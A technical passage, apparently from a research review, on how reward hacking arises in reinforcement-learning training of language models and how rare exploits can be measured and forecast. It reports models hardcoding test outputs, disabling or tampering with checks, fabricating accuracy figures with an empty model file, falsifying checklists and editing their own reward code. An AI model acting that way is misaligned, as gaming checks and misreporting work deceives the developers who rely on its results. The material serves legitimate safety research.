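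Hardcoding should also transfer better between problems. A model that learns to copy the expected outputs into if-statements can do so on any problem with visible examples, whereas a flawed algorithm that happens to give the right output for one example is little help on the next problem.

SimHack's weights offer some support for this. Deng and colleagues ranked problems by how much a hack on each one raised the probability of hacking on others. The top problem was about colouring a grid, and the response they show for it returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three specific inputs and 0 for everything else. The responses they show for the next two problems are less clear-cut. One returned its input in nearly every case, and the other joined some strings in reverse order. Three examples don't establish which kinds of hack transfer best, and the ranking comes from a fitted model rather than an intervention.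 Training without the highest-ranked problems would be a more direct test.

### What an average starting frequency leaves out

An average hack rate doesn't show whether a policy hacks occasionally on every problem or often on a few, and how much this matters depends on how well hacking transfers between problems. Without transfer, a policy that hacks on only ten of the 992 problems could quickly learn to hack on those, but its overall hack rate would stay near 1% and never reach onset. With strong transfer, hacking could spread from either starting point.

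The average also ignores how many of the same problems the model can solve. If hacking has a single score shared across all problems, the plain policy gradient initially raises that score in proportion to the average of

p × (1 − q),

where p is the starting frequency of successful hacks on a problem and q is the honest success rate there. A policy that hacks in 0.1% of rollouts overall, but only on problems it never solves, gets ten times the initial push of one whose hacks occur only on problems it solves 90% of the time. This weighted average takes no extra sampling, because the rollouts that show p also show q.

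Transfer is harder to measure, because the starting policy's rollouts don't show how reinforcing a hack on one problem will affect the others. That has to be learned from training, and SimHack learns it from its reference runs. The simulator learns separate weights for each problem, so it can predict results for new recipes and a larger model, but not for problems missing from the reference runs.

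## Estimating an exploit's probability while it is still rare

Deng and colleagues sampled about a million rollouts to learn how often a starting policy hacked on each of 992 problems. Most developers would sample far fewer. A small sample often contains no hacks, and a sample with no hacks puts only a loose upper limit on the starting frequency.

### What zero hacks can rule out

An exploit that is expected three times in a sample has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. If n independent rollouts contain no exploit, the 95% upper limit on the exploit's starting frequency is therefore about 3/n.

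Suppose a developer samples 1,000 rollouts before training and finds no hacks. The upper limit on the exploit's frequency is then 0.3%. At that frequency, an unchanged policy would hack about 150 times in 51,200 rollouts, the length of the first LeetCode runs. An exploit that is absent from the initial sample could therefore still be plentiful standing variation during training.

Ruling this out takes more sampling than the training run itself. For a run of M rollouts, the upper limit on the expected number of hacks is 3M/n. Lowering it to 0.05, where the exploit clearly counts as effectively new, requires n = 60M, or about three million rollouts in this example. Direct sampling can therefore seldom show that an exploit is new, although a small sample can show that it is standing if a hack turns up.

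Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to safety-trained models and found that testing one response per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from errors by the language model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. A program that checks for a specific exploit, such as a redefined test function, should make fewer such errors.

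A prompt's wording can matter as much as the sample size. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, rewording a prompt raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10^-12 to 0.15%, although the first figure is too small to check by direct sampling. This is another reason to measure the starting frequency on the training prompts themselves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the worst ones in a large deployment. This could help when a training set has more prompts than a developer can test, as long as the tested prompts resemble the rest.

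### Importance sampling with a donor's reasoning

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common. Each sample gets a weight that corrects for how much more or less likely the proposal made it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) used the method for single next tokens. In 2026, EleutherAI tried it on whole coding exploits.

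The experiment used about 1,200 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each problem's validator had one flaw, and the prompt included a hint that gave the model enough information to exploit it. One validator, for example, skipped every test if the code contained a certain string. A second, secure validator identified the hacks among the accepted solutions.

EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits and saved checkpoints. It used supervised fine-tuning because this allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve than reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had earlier struggled to elicit hacking with reinforcement learning. Because the exploits became more common through imitation, not reward, the experiment tests a way of measuring rare exploits but doesn't test the growth laws.

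The method assumes that a reasoning model usually thinks about a rare exploit before carrying it out. It has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on exploitative solutions to the test problems with no reasoning in between.
2. Let the donor reason and answer. It still exploited the validator in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning generally stated the intention.
3. Give the first few words of the donor's reasoning to the model under study, the subject, and let it finish the response.

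For one problem and m attempts, the estimate is

(1/m) × Σ E_i × P_subject(y_i) / P_donor(y_i).

Here y_i is the opening used in attempt i, E_i is 1 if the finished response is a successful exploit and 0 otherwise, and the two probabilities are each model's chance of writing the opening unaided. EleutherAI then averaged over the problems for each type of exploit. Suppose, for example, that the donor writes a certain opening 10% of the time and the subject writes it 0.001% of the time, so the weight is 1/10,000. If half of the completions are exploits, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1/10,000, or 5 × 10^-6, which is how often the subject would write that opening and complete it with an exploit.

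The donor's openings were better suited to this than the alternatives. At the first checkpoint, the donor's five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the subject, or about one in seven million, and led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 400,000 times less likely and led to exploits in 0.5% of attempts. Openings from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to exploits in 3.8% of attempts but were the least likely of all.

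### Estimates five orders of magnitude too low

EleutherAI compared the estimates with direct sampling, mostly 64 attempts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling | Direct rate divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^-9 | 2.9 × 10^-4 | 97,000 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^-3 | 60 |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10^-8 | 4.5 × 10^-3 | 90,000 |
| 25 | 3.1 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-2 | 35 |
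| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The direct rate at the first checkpoint is uncertain because it comes from only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. But even the lower end of its 95% interval is more than ten thousand times the importance-sampling estimate. The estimates approach the direct rates only once exploits are common enough to measure by counting, and the last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

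An error this large would reverse an exploit's classification. The expected number of hacks in a run of 32,000 rollouts is about 0.0001 under the first estimate and about nine under the direct rate.

The subject had been reaching exploits by a route that the donor's openings didn't cover. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind directly sampled exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the 56 exploits contained no such words. By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 16.7% of 192 exploits, and where such words occurred, the first typically came 41% of the way through the reasoning. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. The two at the first checkpoint fit this description, since one requires only a certain string in the code and the other requires only a function that accepts an extra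 argument. A model could plausibly write either by taking the hint in the prompt as an instruction.

In theory the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is correct, but a single run can still be badly wrong. Suppose a model hacks deliberately with a probability of 10^-8 and accidentally with a probability of 3 × 10^-4, and the donor produces an accidental hack once in a million attempts. A run of a thousand attempts will almost always contain only deliberate hacks, which gives an estimate near 10^-8 when the true probability is about 3 × 10^-4. About one run in a thousand will contain an accidental hack, whose weight is so large that the estimate jumps to 0.3. These rare overestimates bring the average up to the correct value.

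Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that accurate estimation generally takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the proposal. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) explains that the target for a rare event is the model's own distribution restricted to cases where the event happens. In the invented example, D is about ln(1,000,000), so the researcher would need about a million samples.

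Accidental exploits, such as the unfinished stubs on LeetCode, count as much towards the starting frequency as deliberate ones. Searching a model's reasoning for scheming would therefore miss much of the standing variation.

The estimate and the direct rate agreed better for four more complicated types of exploit. At checkpoint 25, the estimate was 8.1 × 10^-4 and the direct rate was 9.9 × 10^-4. But with 64 attempts on each of the 62 problems involved, that direct rate amounts to about four exploits. Direct sampling found none at earlier checkpoints, which only limits the rate to at most about 0.08%. The earlier estimates are all below this limit, so they could be right or far too low.

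### A perfect classification of 16 cases

EleutherAI also tested whether the trend in the estimates could predict which exploits the model would learn. For each type of exploit, it fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used the slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. The 16 cases were eight types of exploit in the exploit-trained model and the same eight in a control model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics. The rate exceeded 10% in six cases, all in the exploit-trained model.

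The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case that exceeded 10% had a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case that didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. The donor method scored 0.90 at the earlier of two cutoffs and 1.00 at the later one. At the later cutoff, openings from the Qwen donor scored 0.82 and those from Claude scored 0.52.

EleutherAI itself distrusts the perfect score because the control model's training data differed from the exploit data in style, format and content, so the task was mostly to tell two very different models apart. In practice, the task would be to predict the outcome of a single reinforcement-learning run, in which the model might also find exploits that nobody is monitoring.

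This caution is warranted because most of the comparisons are between the exploit-trained model and the control. The six positive and ten negative cases make 60 pairs, and 48 of them compare the two models. A method that could tell the models apart but only guessed at the ranking within the exploit-trained one would average 0.90, the same as the score at the earlier cutoff. To score 1.00, it would also have to rank two types in the exploit-trained model below the other six, which would happen by chance one time in 28. EleutherAI also describes the training inconsistently, naming the 14 training types of exploit in one place and the problems with the held-out types in another, so it is unclear how far the model had to generalize.

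### Proposals that cover more routes

Importance sampling has worked better on other rare outputs. Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to a model's internal activations, and could switch back to the original model after the first part of a response. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4, matching the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Refusal may be an easier obstacle than the ones in coding exploits. Once a model has begun to comply with a harmful request, it can often continue normally, so weakening the refusal raises the probability of most of the ways it could give a harmful answer. The tested models also answered without a long chain of reasoning, so the importance weights had less text over which to become erratic.

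In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call the failure EleutherAI ran into under-coverage. They adjust the model's parameters to make the event more common, and limit the adjustment when a few samples start to carry most of the weight in the estimate. They tested this on events with independently known probabilities as low as 10^-9. For events below 10^-7 in the small model GPT-2, 128 samples per estimate gave a 95th-percentile error that averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16. This would often be precise enough to tell standing exploits from new ones. But many of the events were as simple as the presence of certain tokens. The method also needs a smooth signal to guide the adjustment, and that signal is harder to write for a working exploit.

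*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, with no separate proposal. It pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial responses that look most likely to lead to the event, and divides each one's probability among its copies. In a test on toxic stories, the researchers widened the definition of toxicity after sampling. Two proposal-based methods then gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the original definition, while three of the four versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. But on the story prompt they report in most detail, the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Applying the method to exploits would also require a way to recognize a half-written response that will end in one,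 which seems difficult when the exploit is an accident.

### Asking the model about finished hacks

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for early warnings in what a model can explain about its tests. They use PRIME to mean a learned ability to judge solutions, predict what the tests will accept and explain how to exploit the difference. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming-contest problems. The reward came from a pytest program that could be exploited with always-equal objects, early exits and patched test reports, the same three exploits as in the synthetic-document studies.

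At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of problems with finished solutions, some of them hacks. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether some mechanism could let it pass despite failing the task. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The solutions never changed, so the scores couldn't rise merely because the model had started to write different code.

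The scores for the three questions crossed a threshold of 0.25 at about steps 27, 47 and 103, in that order. Linear probes, which measure how far a model's internal activations point in a direction associated with high scores, crossed their thresholds a few steps before the scores did, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

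The first of these rises is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring guide requires a clear verdict on whether the solution is correct, even if that verdict is wrong. At step 40, after this score had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still defended 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and the model acknowledged the failure in 74% of cases. The early rise may therefore mostly reflect the model becoming more willing to give verdicts. A high score on the third question is more informative because it requires a specific mechanism. The shift from defending hacks to acknowledging them is also consistent with EleutherAI's finding that early exploits look accidental and later ones deliberate.

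To forecast hacking, Beigi and colleagues combined the answers into one number, the share of fixed hacks on which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions. This share passed 35% near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. The 35% threshold is descriptive, and a different one would change the length of the warning. Across checkpoints, hacking typically followed within about 20 steps when the share was 55%, and after more than 60 steps when it was 15%.

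A model that is better at recognizing hacks does not necessarily produce them more often. Among the instruction-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters that Beigi and colleagues trained, Llama 3 had the highest combined score (82%) but the lowest hack rate (48%).

Less encouragingly, the LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports that probes and simple output checks both detected hacking by Qwen2.5-0.5B almost perfectly on an arithmetic task with a planted bug in the reward checker. This bears little on forecasting, because the model learned only obvious hacks and the post compared ways of detecting them. Beigi and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, also reached a combined score of only 10% and hacked in 8% of rollouts.

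### Whether a quiet hack rate can hide a changing policy

The growth laws assume that training only changes the shares of fixed types. If so, two checkpoints with the same hack rate and honest success rate should change in the same way with further training. If PRIME measures something that the hack rate doesn't capture, this assumption is wrong.

Beigi and colleagues tested this by grouping 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by their current hack rate and combined score. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with low scores averaged a 5% hack rate 20 steps later, and those with high scores averaged 37%. But a rate below 5% can mean anything from just under one hack in twenty rollouts to one in ten thousand or fewer, and under the growth laws these starting rates lead to very different later rates. The score could therefore predict later hacking partly because it distinguishes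 higher current rates from lower ones within this range. Counting hacks in several thousand rollouts at each checkpoint would remove much of this ambiguity.

Another comparison in the same data is harder to explain that way. Checkpoints that already hacked in 15–30% of rollouts but had low scores averaged only 25% hacking 20 steps later, less than the quiet checkpoints with high scores. If hacking grew at the same rate in all policies, the ones that started ahead would stay ahead, so the policies must have differed in something besides their hack rates. Perhaps they differed in how reliably they could carry out an exploit or how readily it spread between problems. Or some runs may have had both higher scores and faster growth for an unrelated reason.

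In a further experiment, Beigi and colleagues waited until about step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of rollouts, and then switched a copy of it to a reward based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 3%, but the combined score stayed at about 73%. When they restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Beigi and colleagues interpret the fast return of hacking as a sign that the ability had survived. Under the growth laws, there may be a simpler explanation, because a policy that hacks 3% of the time already produces plenty of hacks to reinforce. With standardized rewards and large groups, the difference in speed would follow if the original policy had hacked in about 0.1% of rollouts. Under the plain gradient, a rate of about 0.4% would be enough. Only the natural-gradient law would require an implausibly low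 rate, below one in 100 million. Without knowing the original rate, we can't conclude from the fast return that the policy had changed in a way that its hack rate didn't reflect.

Removing the activation directions associated with all three scores lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, which is more direct evidence that the directions affect hacking. Coding accuracy without a test program fell only from 61% to 59%. The removal also increased ordinary failures, so the directions are not specific to hacking.

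If training builds such abilities before hacks become common, an exploit that was too unlikely to be sampled at step zero could become likely enough while the hack rate still looks flat. A single measurement before training can't detect this change, so a developer would have to repeat the measurement at later checkpoints.

### Two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining

A comparison of finished models can't replace these measurements, even when the models share their pretraining. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, such as searching logs or training a small classifier, in an environment that left shortcuts open. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and pretraining. According to Thaman, V3's later training was mainly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight from the base model to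 reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of evaluations (95% interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%).

If the counts are right, the difference is too large to be chance, but the smaller figures are hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. Thaman reports a rate between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in each of four task families. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so even one exploit would be 1.7% of the steps.

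The models also cheated in different ways. V3's main exploit was reading answers from files left near the task. R1-Zero's exploits were mostly skipping required steps or tampering with the evaluation. In one task, R1-Zero inferred that the checker never loaded the trained model, so it invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

R1-Zero and V3 descend separately from a base model that Thaman didn't test. V3's fine-tuning could have made some exploits rarer than they were in that base model, so their rarity in V3 doesn't show that reinforcement learning created them in R1-Zero. The two pipelines also differ in more than the use of reinforcement learning, so Thaman calls the comparison observational.

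Even if V3 had been the starting policy, its low rate would not show where the exploits came from. Thaman's confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored evaluations per model. If V3 never tampered in 275 evaluations, its true tampering rate on these tasks could still be as high as 1.1%, which would be about 350 instances in 32,000 rollouts. The rate also depends on task difficulty. On harder versions with the same shortcuts, V3's overall exploit rate rose to 3.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no exploits on the standard versions, reached 1.8%.

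## Runs in which no exploit appears, and exploits the starting model never samples

In most published experiments on reward hacking, the model learned to hack, usually with exploits common enough for the starting policy to sample. These runs can't show what happens with exploits that the starting policy effectively never samples. Runs in which the model didn't learn to hack could, but a low hack rate at the end of training has several possible causes. The policy may never have sampled an exploit, it may have sampled exploits that earned no more reward than its honest solutions, or it may have learned to hack a few problems without generalizing to others.

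### Qwen 3 and 26 types of exploit

Before its work on importance sampling, EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking in Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 or 14 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning alone. Its dataset then had about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for hacks.

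EleutherAI measured hacking by the gap between the rewards from the flawed validator and the secure one. In the run it describes, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap also overstates the hacking, because many of the differences came from genuine but buggy attempts that passed weak tests.

Telling the model to look for hacks doesn't change the reward for an exploit, but it makes the model try exploits more often. If exploits had failed to spread only because honest solutions received just as much reward, the instruction should have made less difference. So exploits probably failed to spread partly because the model rarely tried them, although EleutherAI doesn't report how often the models used each exploit before training.

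EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't generalize a tendency to hack from one problem to another. To test this, it fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and evaluated them on the other 13 types. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The two models were therefore about equally able to find new exploits but differed in how readily they used them unprompted. But the fine-tuned Qwen model was larger than the ones that had failed to hack, and it had learned from examples rather than rewards.

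Poor generalization matters more in this dataset than on LeetCode, where one empty test function works on every problem. Suppose the starting policy uses an exploit that works in 0.1% of its rollouts on each problem. In a run of 32,000 rollouts, a single exploit that works everywhere appears about 32 times. If 26 exploits each work on an equal share of the problems, each appears only about 1.2 times. The total number of hacks is the same, but rewarding one makes the others more likely only if the policy learns something general, such as looking for flaws in the validator.

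The logs could probably show why the runs failed. If the early rollouts contain almost no hacks, the exploits were too rare. If one type of exploit spread on its own problems while the others stayed rare, the model failed to generalize. If hacks kept appearing on problems the model could already solve but never became more common, their advantage was probably too small.

### Gridworlds where the honest route was missing

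Training can also fail to find the honest solution. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid-based games into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. Each game has an observed reward, which training uses. Some also have a separate hidden reward, which measures whether the model did what the designers wanted.

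In Boat Race, the model is meant to complete laps of a circuit but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All four models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward near zero, compared with around 50 for completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the policy never sampled the lap-completing strategy.

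Their own results suggest that even if an occasional complete lap had turned up during training, it might not have been reinforced much, because laps earned almost the same reward as stepping back and forth. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without any training on the game and earned an observed reward of only 24.

A second game, Absent Supervisor, has a short path through a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is absent, the short path earns more reward than the safe one, so training would favour this exploit even if the policy explored enough to sample both paths. An instruction to explore delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it, and a mild bonus for varied output had no visible effect.

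Island Navigation is a better candidate for a solution missing from the starting model. The smaller models misidentified water as the goal and learned to walk into it, which ended the episode before they lost many points for wasted steps. Reaching the real goal earns far more. At 14 billion parameters, one run found the goal and came close to the maximum score, but this result was not stable across the three seeds. Large differences between runs are expected if the first success depends on luck. Before training, the 14B model had the same poor average in all five batches of ten episodes, so none of the 50 episodes can have reached the goal. But 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 6%, and at that rate the solution would be common enough to count as standing variation.

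Çağatan and Zhao also argue that training created the exploits, because the untrained models scored near the minimum on both rewards and the gap between the two appeared only later. But an average score is too crude to rule out rare exploits. If 1% of untrained episodes had already used the Boat Race exploit, the average observed reward would have risen by only about half a point, less than the variation between seeds. The exploit appeared immediately in training, which suggests that the starting policy did sample it.

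### Solutions gained and lost in training

Most evidence on whether training can produce responses the starting policy wouldn't sample comes from honest solutions to mathematics, coding and logic problems. *The Invisible Leash* compares models before and after reinforcement learning on the same questions. A question is accessible to a model at a threshold ε if a single response has a probability above ε of passing verification. Researchers can't observe this probability directly, so they sample n responses and record whether at least one passes. A question counts as a gain if only the trained model succeeds, and as a loss if only the starting policy does.

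The main case is ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training. The ProRL paper argues that long training extends what a model can solve, especially in areas its earlier training covered poorly. Mingjie Liu, its first author, also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*. The comparison used up to 8,192 samples per question in mathematics and 2,048 on most other benchmarks.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
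|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |

Both versions lost far more questions than they gained, although they became much better at answering correctly on the first attempt. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, newly solved questions made up at most 2% of the trained model's successes.

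Chance accounts for some of the gains and losses. If each of n samples has a 1/n probability of success both before and after training, a question has a 23% chance of counting as a gain and the same chance of counting as a loss. Because these chances are equal, they can't explain why losses outnumber gains so consistently, but lucky guesses might explain part of the imbalance. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Training makes a model's final answers less varied, so it makes fewer lucky guesses even if its reasoning improves.

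The clearest gains came from tasks that a program can generate in large numbers. When colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the starting policy never succeeded at the first attempt, while the trained model succeeded 88% of the time. The starting policy solved 41% of the questions with 1,024 attempts per question and 90% with 4,096, so it could already produce most of these solutions, but very rarely. On boxnet, another of these tasks, the trained model solved 49% of the questions and the starting policy 35%, with 16,384 attempts per question. A question with no successes in that many attempts could still have a success probability of up to about 0.018% (the 95% upper limit).

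*The Invisible Leash* suggests that such gains may come from combining skills the model already has. For example, a model may often choose the right colour for one vertex but rarely do so for all 20. Rewarding complete solutions could make each choice more reliable, so that the model gets all 20 right more often. A simpler possibility is that training taught the model the answer format, although the researchers accepted several formats to reduce this effect. They tested neither explanation separately.

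The gains on 20-vertex graphs might also come from training on easier versions of the task. The same starting policy coloured 15-vertex graphs correctly on 10% of first attempts, and ProRL's training included puzzles from the same collection. If the training set contained smaller graphs, the policy could have learned a method from its frequent successes on those and applied it to larger ones.

Supervised fine-tuning seems better than reinforcement learning at adding solutions. *The Invisible Leash* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same mathematics dataset and sampled 256 responses per question. On the Minerva benchmark, the fine-tuned model solved 28 questions that the starting model had not, and failed 18 that it had solved. With reinforcement learning, the model gained 12 questions and lost 34. This fits *Countdown-Code*, where demonstrations introduced exploits that reinforcement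 learning alone had not produced in most models.

### What carries over from solutions to exploits

An honest solution usually answers only one question, whereas an exploit may work on hundreds of prompts. If the starting policy fails a problem 8,192 times out of 8,192, its chance of solving it could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 26 training rollouts on the problem would produce about 0.01 successes on average, so the solution is effectively new. An exploit with the same frequency on every prompt would appear about 12 times in 32,000 rollouts. An exploit that is also absent from 8,192 samples can therefore still appear many times during training.

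The losses may carry over more directly, because training on honest successes can also make a rare exploit harder to sample. *The Invisible Leash* reports one run in which the number of lost questions on an olympiad benchmark rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300. If rare exploits behave like rare solutions, some could disappear from the standing variation before they can spread.

A response can also be new even if none of its parts are. *Sparse but Critical* let a base model write solutions to AIME problems but substituted the trained model's token where the two models' predictions differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per response, raised accuracy from about 8% to over 25%. If an exploit depends on a similar number of choices, training could make it common by raising the probability of each one, provided the intermediate changes earn reward.

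Training settings also affect how much more likely a rare choice can become. In *Sparse but Critical*, raising the upper limit on updates increased the share of promoted tokens that had been very improbable in the base model. Golechha and colleagues had to loosen the same kind of limit before models trained only on synthetic documents learned to hack.

### One lucky sample

The simplest way for an effectively new exploit to enter training is for the policy to sample it by chance. If the exploit's expected count in a run is 0.03, the policy will sample it in about 3% of runs, so a developer who trains many models will see it occasionally.

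But one sample is seldom enough for an exploit to take over. If an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million per rollout and a very large update multiplies its odds by 2.7, it will still take nearly 3,000 more steps of 128 rollouts, on average, to appear again. A single sample matters much more if the policy learns something general from it, or if the exploit was already close to being standing variation.

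### Two steps with a probability of one in a thousand

Rewarding part of an exploit can make the full exploit much easier to reach. Suppose that on the median task the starting policy opens the test file in 0.1% of rollouts and deletes the checks in 0.1% of those. The full exploit then has a starting frequency of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A run has 500 steps with 64 rollouts each, or 32,000 rollouts in total.

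If opening the file earns nothing by itself, the policy has to sample both actions together. This takes about 15,600 training steps on average, and the chance that it happens during the run is 3%.

Now suppose opening the file does earn a reward, for instance because reading the expected answers helps the model write an honest solution that passes. The policy first opens the file after about 16 steps, on average. If nearly all rollouts open it by step 200, about one rollout in a thousand then contains the complete exploit, which first appears after another 16 steps, on average.

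| | Opening the file earns nothing | Opening the file earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency of the complete exploit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Frequency after step 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected number in the last 300 steps | 0.02 | 19 |
| Chance of at least one in the last 300 steps | 2% | nearly 100% |

The complete exploit starts at the same frequency in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them by sampling the starting policy for complete exploits. The developer would also have to measure how common the first step is and whether it earns a reward.

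Even if the model samples the complete exploit, the exploit may not take over. Deleting the checks must get more reward than opening the file and then solving the problem honestly. If reading the answers is enough to pass every time, deleting the checks adds no reward, so training won't favor it. The example also assumes that the second step stays at one in a thousand while the first spreads. It could become rarer, because nearly all the rewarded rollouts that open the file don't delete the checks.

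Wong and colleagues' filtered LeetCode runs may contain a natural example of such a chain, in which the rewarded first step was a correct solution that included tests the model had written itself.

### From flattery to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattery to falsifying a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested the models on a task they hadn't been trained on, in which a model could edit the code that computed its own reward. Some models edited it. Denison and colleagues suspected that the more serious behaviours "may be too complex to be discovered via exploration" without the earlier stages.

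McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tried to reproduce this result with GPT-4o-mini. At each stage they sampled responses, kept those with a high enough reward and fine-tuned the model on them before moving to the next task. They stopped a run if fewer than ten responses qualified, which ended two of the three runs early. None of the three produced reward tampering. A chain therefore continues only if, after each stage, the model produces the next rewarded behaviour often enough for it to be sampled.

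The researchers then let the model attempt a task up to five times during data collection. After each failed attempt, they showed it its reward and had it reflect on how to improve. Two of the three runs trained this way produced some reward tampering even when the final test allowed only one attempt, though it remained very rare. With only three runs per method, the difference could easily be due to chance.

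The effect of reflection on an untrained model is clearer. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist against instructions in 10,000 single attempts, so the 95% upper limit on the frequency of this exploit is 0.03%. When the model could see its reward, reflect and try again, it falsified the checklist in 2% of 512 rollouts. Its weights hadn't changed, so the difference came from the earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt. If training allows several attempts, measuring an exploit's frequency on single attempts can therefore make it look effectively new when the starting model could already produce it.

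Reflection didn't make every exploit available. Without fine-tuning, neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o tampered with its reward in these tests. The tasks were also artificial, because only cheating could earn a high reward. Every response the researchers selected for fine-tuning therefore involved cheating. In ordinary training, honest successes would compete with cheating.

The series of tasks also differs from the two-step example in that flattering a user isn't part of editing a reward function, whereas opening a test file is part of deleting its checks. If training on flattery makes reward tampering more likely, it must do so by changing something the two tasks share, such as a readiness to pursue a high score.

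### Changes learned on other prompts

Rewards on one set of prompts can make an exploit more likely on others, even if the policy has never sampled it there. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, models that had learned to disable a test later hardcoded answers on different problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar results, in which models trained on demonstrations of low-stakes hacks later used new hacks in other environments.

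*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) measured how training on one exploit affects the rate of a different one. Training a model to exploit a sycophancy reward raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%, and training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

Both behaviours were already common, so these results don't show that transfer can produce a new exploit, but they give an idea of how large its effect is. The odds of code gaming rose about ninefold. If the same factor applied to an exploit that starts at a frequency of one in a million, the expected count in 32,000 rollouts would rise from 0.03 to 0.3, so the exploit would still probably not appear.

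Transfer that continues throughout a run could have a much larger effect. If updates on other prompts add 0.1 to an exploit's log-odds at every step, as in the earlier example for SimHack, the exploit's frequency rises from one in a million to one in a thousand in about 69 steps. The policy would probably not sample the exploit in those steps, so its measured hack rate would stay at zero.

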